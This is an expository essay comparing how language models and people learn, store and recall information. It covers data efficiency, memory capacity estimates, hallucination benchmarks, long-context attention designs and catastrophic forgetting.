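*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public scores for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The leading model, built by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University, averaged 42.25 over nine measures. The best model from any other team averaged 41.80. Two of the measures concern how closely a model resembles human readers and learners, so the average isn't a percentage of correct answers.

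On the grammar test, the team's two main models and the eight best from elsewhere scored between 67% and 73%. Pythia-160m scored 74%, although it had read more than 20,000 times as many words, not counting repeated text. The versions of the test may differ slightly. For basic grammar, much of the apparent gap between children and models came from how people had trained the models.

The same ten models did much worse on everyday physical judgments, such as how to use a household object, scoring 36% to 41% where guessing would give 37.5%. They also scored only 17% to 29% on keeping track of objects that someone moves. More text helps somewhat with general knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the 100-million-word track's best score on a test of basic world knowledge, 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split in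 models that learned from transcripts of individual children's surroundings. Grammar improved acceptably with more data, but meaning and world knowledge improved less than they did with synthetic text. Perhaps adults seldom tell a child that a dropped cup falls, because the child can see it.

Even these models have an advantage over infants. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that most of them go through their data between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears each sentence once. Raviv and colleagues trained a model under conditions closer to a child's. It started with no knowledge of language and received the speech around one child day by day, in the original order, though in a clean synthetic voice. After each day it replayed some speech from earlier days, loosely as a sleeping brain is thought to do. It learned thousands of words at about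 the same pace as the child, and the replay was key to this result.

### Getting more out of the same text

Repetition also helps large models, up to a point. Reading the same text four times can work almost as well as reading four times as much new text, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

In a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, researchers found pairs of related documents in a training set and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used this model to produce new documents and mixed them into the training text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given them. In a 2026 method, a model first practises on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, which contain no language, and has to infer the rule behind each one. It then learns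 ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and this practice helps more than a warm-up on ten times as much web text.

Yang and colleagues explain why the form of the text matters. Suppose a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and a model must later work out where the key is. A model that has often seen "key" near "drawer" can get many ordinary sentences right without learning to track where the key went. In their experiments, exact repetition taught models to use context differently than paraphrase did. When they hid more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to look further back, and tried to preserve what it already did well, its average score rose from 42.02 to 42.25.

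These gains are small next to a gap of 60,000 or more, and they may not multiply when combined. Most also use extra computing power to reduce the data needed. Byrnes considers such tricks somewhat irrelevant to a comparison with people, since a person isn't taking in anything new while replaying a memory. A machine has a practical advantage here, because its owner can add chips to reread and rewrite old material while other chips take in new text. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on data from a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good text.

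### Slow learning and quick learning

All of this concerns training, where a model learns slowly through small changes to its weights. A trained model can learn very quickly from text in its context window. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar notation, it will often use the notation correctly. It can follow a software manual after one reading, or use a grammar book to translate a little of a language it barely knows.

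A model needs a lot of training before it can learn quickly from the text in its prompt. This kind of learning relies on circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier point in the text where a similar pattern occurred and continue it the same way. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The BabyLM organizers looked into testing entries on some tasks with a prompt alone, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably from context, so they kept retraining the models for each of those tasks. Children can learn quickly after hearing far less language. Frank noted in 2023 that even children who have heard relatively little can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

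A large model learns inefficiently during training but often efficiently afterwards, because the general patterns it learned from all that reading let it make sense of a new document at once.

### Links between fields

Years of work in one field give a person practice, feedback and a sense of which results to trust. Wide reading helps in a different way, because the answer to a question in one field is sometimes found in another. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in papers on fish oil that it made blood flow more easily, and in papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, that patients' blood was unusually thick. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and it later helped some patients in a small trial.

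Any large medical library held both sets of papers, but nobody had a reason to read them together. The obstacle wasn't how much people could read. Training a model on both at least brings them into one set of weights, which no library or team of specialists does.

However, ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for connecting the two sets of papers. It teaches the model which tokens go together within a document, and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining was meant to add the relations between documents. A model could predict both sets well and never connect them. The link is easy to spot if both are in its context window, but that requires somebody to have chosen the right papers.

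A machine could try every pair of papers. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs. At 40 cents per million tokens, reading just the abstracts of every pair would cost a little over $100 million, not counting any reasoning about them. That is expensive but possible, and no group of people could do it. Checking the results would be harder. If one pair in a million looked promising, there would be 500,000 ideas to check, and many would need a laboratory or a clinical trial.

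AI systems already do a narrower version of this. In one that Genewein and colleagues mention, many AI agents propose competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. People chose that question, so the example doesn't show whether a model would notice such a link while doing something else. To test that, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before a known discovery like Swanson's, and a task that gave no hint of the discovery. They would also have to count the false links the model proposed.

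### When reading makes up for slow learning

If V4-Pro learned only a ten-thousandth as much from each word as a person does, its 8,500 lifetimes of reading would teach it slightly less than one lifetime of reading teaches a person. But current models can answer questions on more subjects than anyone has time to study, so they can't be that inefficient at everything. The comparison with children measures how much language a learner needs to become fluent, not how much reading it takes to learn a subject like chemistry.

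Superhuman reading probably leads to superhuman knowledge of subjects people have written a great deal about. A model trains on the main points of tax law and organic chemistry in hundreds of different wordings, and few people know both subjects well. The advantage shrinks where there is little to read. If the whole literature on a rare disease is three case reports, a doctor who studies them may remember more than a model that trained on them once. With the reports in its context window, the model might use them as well as the doctor, but only for that session.

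## Knowledge stored in a model's weights

A model's weights must hold everything it retains from its reading. Capacity is the amount of information the weights can hold, and fidelity is how exactly the model can reproduce it. Reliability, which is separate from both, is the model's ability to recognize gaps in its memory and not fill them with guesses. For example, someone who once learned the periodic table and can still name 80 of the 118 elements is reliable if they admit to having forgotten the rest. Someone who remembers 98 and makes up the other 20 has retained more information but is less reliable.

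### How much people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human long-term memory. People who have read a text or looked at photographs do better on a later test than people who never saw the material, and Landauer converted that difference into bits. People stored around two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, after subtracting what people forget, this came to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

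The much larger figures in popular articles come from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a tiny piece of rat brain from electron microscope images. In a few places, the output fibre of one neuron formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses had received the same signals and were almost exactly the same size, so the brain seems to control synapse size precisely. The researchers calculated that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and each stores that much, the total is about 59 terabytes, nearly half a million times Landauer's estimate.

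Both figures could be right, because Bartol and colleagues estimated how much the brain could store, while Landauer estimated how much people could retrieve. Many synapses are used for seeing and moving, and the brain probably spreads each memory over a lot of them. Landauer's tests also miss most of what people learn when they practise a physical skill, such as playing the violin. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. For a language model, the size of the weights file corresponds to Bartol's figure, and the information that researchers can show the model has stored corresponds to Landauer's.

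People who break memory records don't seem to have more memory capacity than other people. In 2005 Chao Lu, a graduate student in China, recited 67,890 digits of pi, which is only about 28 kilobytes. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues later found that he could repeat only a normal number of digits after hearing them once. He had memorized pi by turning pairs of digits into images and joining the images into stories. *Routes to remembering* (Maguire and colleagues, 2003) found that memory champions were not exceptionally intelligent and had no visible differences in brain structure. Nearly all of them memorized items by imagining them placed along a route.

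Memorizing a long text word for word takes people a great deal of time. John Basinger began to learn Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 and needed about nine years for its 10,565 lines. Patihis and colleagues found in 2013 that even people who can remember what they did on almost any date of their adult lives form false memories in laboratory tests about as readily as anyone else.

### How researchers measure a model's capacity

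Encyclopedia questions are a poor measure of how much a model can store, because nobody knows how often each fact came up in training or how much the model could guess. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided these problems by inventing the facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify, and a university was one of 300, which takes about 8. Each person's details took about 48 bits in total, plus a few more for the name.

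The researchers wrote these details out as ordinary English sentences and trained models on them from scratch. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of nearly 4 million of these people.

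For a model to store 2 bits per parameter, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training, though not always in the same words. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the model stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the model learned which passages were worth storing.

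The wording of the training text also affects whether a model can use the facts it stores. In an earlier experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model that had seen each biography in only one form could recite it but usually failed to answer questions about the person.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits of information, and each sequence contains 704. Because the sequences have no patterns to learn, a model can predict one only if it has memorized it. If its predictions are good enough to compress a sequence to 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604.

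As the researchers added more sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off. They took this plateau as the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

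The gap between the two results is small, given how different the tasks are. But the number of bits stored per parameter can vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test in which very small models had to memorize random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### What fits into 1.6 trillion parameters

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold 5.8 trillion bits, or 720 gigabytes. The model's 33 trillion tokens of training text take up 130 to 160 terabytes, depending on whether a token averages 4 or 4.8 bytes. That is roughly 200 times what the parameters could hold.

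That comparison overstates the problem, because text can be compressed. Zheng and Meister put English at one bit per character. At that rate, perfect compression would shrink the text to between 16 and 20 terabytes, which is still more than 20 times the model's capacity. Removing duplicates would help a bit more, but the model could not store most of the detail.

By the same calculation, the largest K2-Horizon model, whose training data and weights are public, could store a smaller share of its training text. According to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the model has 379 billion parameters in a 758-gigabyte file, or 16 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, only 171 gigabytes of the file would be stored information. The main stage of training covered 15.1 trillion tokens, which at the same 4 to 4.8 bytes per token is around 400 times that amount.

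Having to discard detail may help a model generalize. When Morris and colleagues trained their models on real web text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. After that, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model has to use the same space for many passages, so it stores the general patterns they share. On the largest training sets, from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, the models reproduced passages they had trained on no more often than passages they hadn't.

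The figure of 720 gigabytes is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the capacity test on random tokens had about 20 million parameters, and V4-Pro has 80,000 times as many. V4-Pro also uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any one token. That may not matter much, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3 in models built this way, with 32 separate blocks of which only some run at a time. The mix of training data probably matters more. Real text is full of junk and of facts that appear only a few times, and the weights also have to store grammar and problem-solving skills.

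At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, V4-Pro's capacity would be 400 gigabytes, and at 0.8 bits it would be 160 gigabytes. Even the lowest estimate for V4-Pro is over a thousand times Landauer's estimate for a person, while the highest is about one-eightieth of the figure from counting synapses. Landauer's estimate is the fairer comparison because, like the estimates for V4-Pro, it counts only what tests can bring out. It would have to be too low by a factor of a thousand for a person to have stored as much as V4-Pro.

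### Whole books from memory

Models retain more detail from some texts than from others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of most books tested. But it had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost completely, and it could produce the whole Harry Potter novel nearly word for word.

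In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried the same with commercial systems. They recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue, so the low figure is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

A single novel takes up very little of a large model's capacity. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words, or 450,000 characters. At one bit per character, it would use about 1/560,000 of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. People have copied and quoted the book widely online, so the model probably had many chances to learn it.

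Models are currently too small to memorize every book word for word. V4-Pro could hold about 13 million books of that length if it held nothing else, not even the ability to answer questions about them. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million books had been published. Hard disks can store all of them exactly and cheaply, so word-for-word recall from the weights matters less than it might seem. The weights are more useful for connecting facts to everything else the model knows, which a disk can't do.

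### Memorizing all of history

History is a good test of machine memory because it contains many facts that nobody can work out by reasoning. A model that has forgotten how to solve an equation may be able to work out the method again, but it can't derive the year a town in Moravia got its charter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Some current models are that large. But Wikidata covers only a small part of history. For example, it may include the year a monastery was founded without including what the monks paid for salt.

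The best-known test of models on history is Hist-LLM, from 2024. Its questions came from the Seshat Global History Databank, in which scholars have recorded features of 600 past societies, such as whether they had a professional army or a written legal code. The model had to classify a feature as present or absent in a given society and period, and the evidence as direct or inferred, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

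GPT-4 Turbo wrongly placed scale armor in ancient Egypt some 1,500 years before it arrived there, and a standing army in a period when Egypt had none. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, suggested that the model had been trained on so much text about standing armies in other ancient empires, such as Persia, that it extended the pattern to Egypt. The compression that lets a model generalize can also produce this sort of mistake.

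Hist-LLM tests more than memory, because scholars can disagree about whether evidence is direct or inferred. The models it tested are also long out of date. Li's test is newer and closer to pure recall. Its 1,400 questions span seven levels of obscurity, and many are about the founding years of universities, bridges, museums and sports clubs. Across 93 models whose size is public, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

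Between September 2023 and June 2026, small models became much better at reasoning, but at a given size they knew no more obscure facts than before. A developer can teach a model to solve problems better without making it bigger, but storing an arbitrary date takes the same number of bits however good the training is.

Li explains the steady 16 points by noting that a few facts appear everywhere on the web and a vast number appear almost nowhere, so each tenfold increase in size lets a model learn slightly rarer facts. On the second most obscure level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the most obscure, the best models scored 22% to 28%, partly by luck. Some of the hardest questions were about computer scientists whose work other researchers had cited only 10 to 50 times, and asked for the person's specialty and one real paper, system or colleague. A local historian would know more than any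 of these models about an equally obscure historical figure, such as a minor official in a provincial town.

More thinking time raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, mostly on moderately obscure facts, and didn't help with the rarest. Thinking can apparently help a model find a fact it has stored, as a person may recall a name after running through the alphabet, but it can't recover a fact the model never stored.

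### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also recall a fact when asked in one direction but fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and then to name each parent's famous child. It could name the parent 79% of the time but the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name her son.

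Training on the sentence "The Treaty of Kiel was signed on 14 January 1814" adjusts the weights so that the date becomes more likely after the name, but it does little to make the name more likely after the date. When the same sentence is in the context window, a model can easily use it in either direction.

People have a milder version of this problem, for example when they try to say the alphabet backwards. It would be a serious handicap for a historian, because answering many good questions means going from a detail to an event, such as finding which treaties were signed in a given January or which towns changed hands in a given year. Developers can reduce the problem by writing the same fact both ways in the training data. A model with time to think can also list every treaty it associates with the period and check each date, although it will miss any it doesn't recall.

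### Wrong answers and no answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure knowledge and reliability together. Its 6,000 short questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and each is difficult enough that only an expert in the field would be likely to know the answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The model has no search engine and is told that declining to answer is better than being wrong.

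The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. To measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, the researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right. At launch in November 2025, the most accurate models answered 39% of the questions correctly, and only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

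Within a year, the best accuracy on the original questions had risen to 67%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company then removed the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on the new version with 68%, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An expert who knew every answer in one of the 42 topics and none in the others would score about 2%.

Reliability has been less predictable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. The published scores are enough to calculate the breakdown of several models' answers.

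| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The last two rows are from the newer, slightly harder set of questions, and one of them adds up to more than 100% because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 knows more than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but gives about four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on the use. A researcher who will check everything may prefer more leads, while someone looking up a drug dose should prefer the model that leaves more questions unanswered.

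A low hallucination rate on its own can be misleading. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but it is a tiny model that can't have stored many of the answers and must have declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is more impressive, though its overall score implies that it answered no more than about 48% correctly. Training a model to be cautious can also hide what it knows. Li found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored below the older Opus 4.6 and attributed this to more frequent refusals, not lost knowledge.

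The benchmark's short questions don't measure how often a model makes errors when it writes at length. HalluHard, a 2026 test, has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 made false or unsupported claims in about 60% of cases when it worked from memory. With web search, the figure was about 30%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Newer models may do better.

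Search reduced errors in both finding real sources and reporting them accurately, but more reporting errors remained. On the research questions, it cut the share of citations to works that didn't exist from 38.6% to 7%, and the share to works that didn't support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. The error rates without search show that a model's weights are a poor record of where facts came from. A historian who remembers a claim usually has some idea whether it came from a charter or a novel, and needs to know this to decide whether to believe it.

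### What the written record lacks

An AI that perfectly remembered every surviving document would still not know most of the past. *Forgotten books* (Kestemont et al., 2022) estimated from the pattern of surviving copies that about a third of medieval Europe's heroic and chivalric tales have disappeared, along with more than 90% of the manuscripts. Most people who ever lived left no writing. The Inca kept records on knotted cords that nobody can fully read today. Much of what survives is still only on paper. The Vatican's main archive alone has some 85 kilometres of shelves.

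The record also contains mistakes and lies. For centuries, educated Europeans accepted as genuine a document in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope authority over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed from its Latin that it was a forgery. A model trained only on texts from before 1440 would have memorized the gift as a fact, and training on more such texts would have increased its confidence. Current models are also trained on texts that describe Valla's work, so they can identify the document as a forgery.

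Obscure facts are more of a problem, because they may have only one source, which nobody has checked. While preparing his questions, Li compared candidate facts from Wikidata with other sources on the web. Between 33% and 46% of the most obscure facts failed the check, depending on the type of fact. A model that had memorized all of Wikidata perfectly would have memorized those too, and it would need other evidence, perhaps from an archive, to tell which were wrong.

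## Working memory and memory of past experience

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns then has to be stored elsewhere, first in the context window. People often compare the context window to human working memory, but the two are measured in different units. If a person can hold four items in mind and a model can hold a million tokens, it doesn't follow that the model's working memory is 250,000 times better.

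### Four items and a million tokens

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and work with at once, such as the digits in a piece of mental arithmetic. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, found a limit of about four in experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the items. One item can contain a lot of information. Most people can't hold the digits 1914194519691989 after hearing them once, but someone who recognizes four famous years has only four items to remember, because the digits of each year are already stored in long-term memory.

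Cowan's four items are things a person can use without looking anything up, while a context window measures how much text a model can look things up in. A context window is more like a 300-page contract on a lawyer's desk than like working memory. The lawyer can check any clause at any time without holding all 300 pages in mind. Unlike the lawyer, the model searches the text again for every token it writes.

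The closest equivalent to Cowan's four items is probably the information a model can combine while computing a single token. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it produces a token. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth that relies only on attention can't follow arbitrarily long chains of steps within a single token. The model can get around this by writing down intermediate results, as people do with long division. Nobody knows how to convert this limit into Cowan's items, so there is no meaningful ratio between the two.

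### What a model does with its context

Suppose page 2 of the contract defines "the Supplier" as a firm in Leeds. When the model reaches "the Supplier" in clause 41, it connects the term to that definition through attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, explains the steps.

In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The key works like an index entry, the value holds the content that later tokens can use, and the query is like a search term. The model multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each earlier token a score *s*, which is high if the query and key match well. The model then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

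weight of token *i* = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₜ)

The output is the average of all the values, using these weights. If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the output comes mostly from the first. Each layer does this many times side by side, in units called heads, which can each score the tokens by different criteria.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in a cache. With ordinary attention, it must keep them all, because a later query might match any of them.

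Long texts therefore require a lot of computation and memory. Token 1,000 needs 1,000 comparisons in each head and token 1,000,000 needs a million, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons per head, and doubling its length quadruples the work. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers. If they all used ordinary attention with 96 heads, the cache would take up about 4.6 megabytes per token, based on codepointer's figures. A million tokens would need 4.6 terabytes, about a million times the size of the text.

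### Two ways to make a long context cheaper

DeepSeek's solution is to merge neighbouring tokens in V4-Pro's cache, which keeps a coarser record of the whole text. Each merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns during training how to set the weights, according to Hugging Face. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged. The model probably loses some exact detail from far back in the text. In the layers that merge 128 tokens into one entry, the average may preserve that a passage was about delivery dates, but it is unlikely to preserve every date.

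DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, also shares cache entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. The cache for a million tokens takes less than a gigabyte, though that is still almost 200 times the size of the text. As the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter.

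Moonshot instead removed the growing cache from most of K3's layers. In these 69 layers, each head has one table of 128 by 128 numbers, which stays the same size however long the text is. To store a token, the head multiplies every number in the token's key by every number in its value and adds the results to the table. To read from the table, the head multiplies it by a query, which returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

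At most 128 keys can be completely distinct from each other, so in a longer text the stored values start to blend. K3 limits this by fading old content and by removing the value stored under a key before writing a new one. If a contract gives a price of €40 on page 10 and changes it to €45 on page 50, these steps help the model use the current price, but it may lose the old one.

A table like this can't reliably return an exact word from far back, so K3's other 24 layers use full attention. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a very small model. With a fixed state of 64 numbers, its error on exact retrieval was 99.4%. Adding one attention layer reduced the error to zero, but it also gave the model more memory, so the two designs weren't equal in size.

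With this mix of layers, K3 needs about 28 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens. It would need 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used the same compressed attention as the 24 full-attention layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the same mix, three fixed-state layers to each full-attention layer. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, also limits how much the 24 layers read. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, these layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, and can still select any of the others for the next token.

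### Finding one thing in a long text

The simplest test of a long context is to hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. By 2025, models did this almost perfectly, but Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models of that time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks.

A harder test, MRCR, uses a long conversation in which the user repeatedly makes nearly the same request, such as for a poem about rain. The hardest version has eight such requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the fourth poem. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected the scores of the leading models in March 2026, when three companies offered context windows of a million tokens. Hugging Face gives the score for V4-Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last two.

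| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Scores fall as the input gets longer. V4-Pro stays above 82% up to 256,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% between 256,000 and 512,000. Astra scores 100% in that range and loses only a few points above it. The website AnotherWrapper's leaderboard puts Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 higher than Astra, at 98.1%. In March, most models were seriously weak at finding things in a million tokens, but by the autumn the best ones had nearly solved the problem.

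No person could read a million tokens and then recite the fourth poem about rain, but a person with a search box could find it in about a minute by searching for "poem about rain" and counting to the fourth match.

### Reasoning over the whole text

The answers to many questions are spread across a text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three tasks using texts of the same lengths. The model found a fact at a fixed position every time, even in 28,000 tokens. It scored 90% at that length when it had to pick out the most common words. When it had to follow a value through six steps scattered through the text, such as "B equals A" and "C equals B", its score had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

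Larger models show a similar gap at much greater lengths. In another test, GraphWalks, the model is given a long list of links between points in a network. In one version, it has to find the points that link directly to a given point. In another, it has to start at one point and find every point a certain number of links away, so a mistake at one step affects the next. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own report on its Mythos 5 model, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the direct links and 79.4 on the longer paths at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the paths.

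*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made the questions harder while keeping its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens. Several leading models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the basic versions, but every model's scores collapsed as the difficulty rose. Another test, OOLONG-synth, joins many small classification problems into one document, and the model has to work out totals, a bit like counting the complaints among 5,000 customer emails. Leading models still have room to improve on that test, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

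How well a model uses evidence can also depend on where the evidence is in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models used evidence least well when it was near the middle, even in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

These results may understate what the best systems can do now. Most of the models are older than Astra, and the only long-context scores for Astra in OpenAI's announcement are on MRCR. A model that can run code could also solve GraphWalks exactly with a short program, as could a person who knows how to write one. Code helps less with the customer emails, because a person or model has to understand each one before a program can count them. A model can read all 5,000 in minutes, perhaps in batches, which gives it a large advantage over a person with a search box, even if it misclassifies some.

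### From one session to the next

Suppose an AI bookkeeper finds out that one supplier bills in dollars, although its invoices show a euro sign. The next instance starts from the same weights and won't have this information unless somebody has saved it.

The easiest way for a model to carry information between sessions is to write a note, such as "this supplier bills in dollars", and read it at the start of the next session. Notes keep the conclusions but lose most of the evidence. This one doesn't record which invoices showed the problem, or whether the supplier promised to fix its template. A model that runs out of context mid-job has the same problem, because the usual remedy, compaction, replaces the old text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes across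 context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

Good notes can replace a lot of context. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, with compaction at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it kept everything in a million-token window. But *EdgeBench* (2026) found that a bigger window helped on longer work. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours, with either a 200,000-token or a million-token window and the same access to files and notes. With the bigger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12.

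A searchable store of old transcripts and documents preserves the exact wording, dates and sources. But the model has to think to search it. Nothing about an invoice with a euro sign suggests that its currency is wrong, so the bookkeeper might never look for the old email that explains it. The only lessons in the original text are those that someone drew at the time.

An operator can also save the cache, so that the model resumes exactly where it stopped. This preserves everything in the context, and the model doesn't have to read it again. Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for input that is already in K3's cache. But the saved cache takes up as much of the context window as before, and it works only with the weights that produced it.

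The last option is to train the model on its experience, which changes the weights. The model can then use what it learned without searching for it or taking up context. A bookkeeper trained on many such cases might become suspicious of odd currency signs from other suppliers too. But it would probably lose the exact wording of the emails and any reliable record of where it learned the lesson, and the training could damage skills unrelated to invoices.

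### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training erases what a network had learned before. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

A network with only two weights can show why learning something new can damage what a network learned before. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. If we then train it to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, only the first weight changes, from 1 to 3, because the second has no effect on this example. The new answer is right, but the old one has become 3 + 1 = 4. Training on both examples together would find weights of 3 and −1, which get both right.

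This is why replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, works well when the old data is available. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other approaches. One slows changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, and the other adds new weights for new skills. All three have drawbacks, since replay requires extra training on old material, protected weights leave less room for learning, and added weights make the model bigger.

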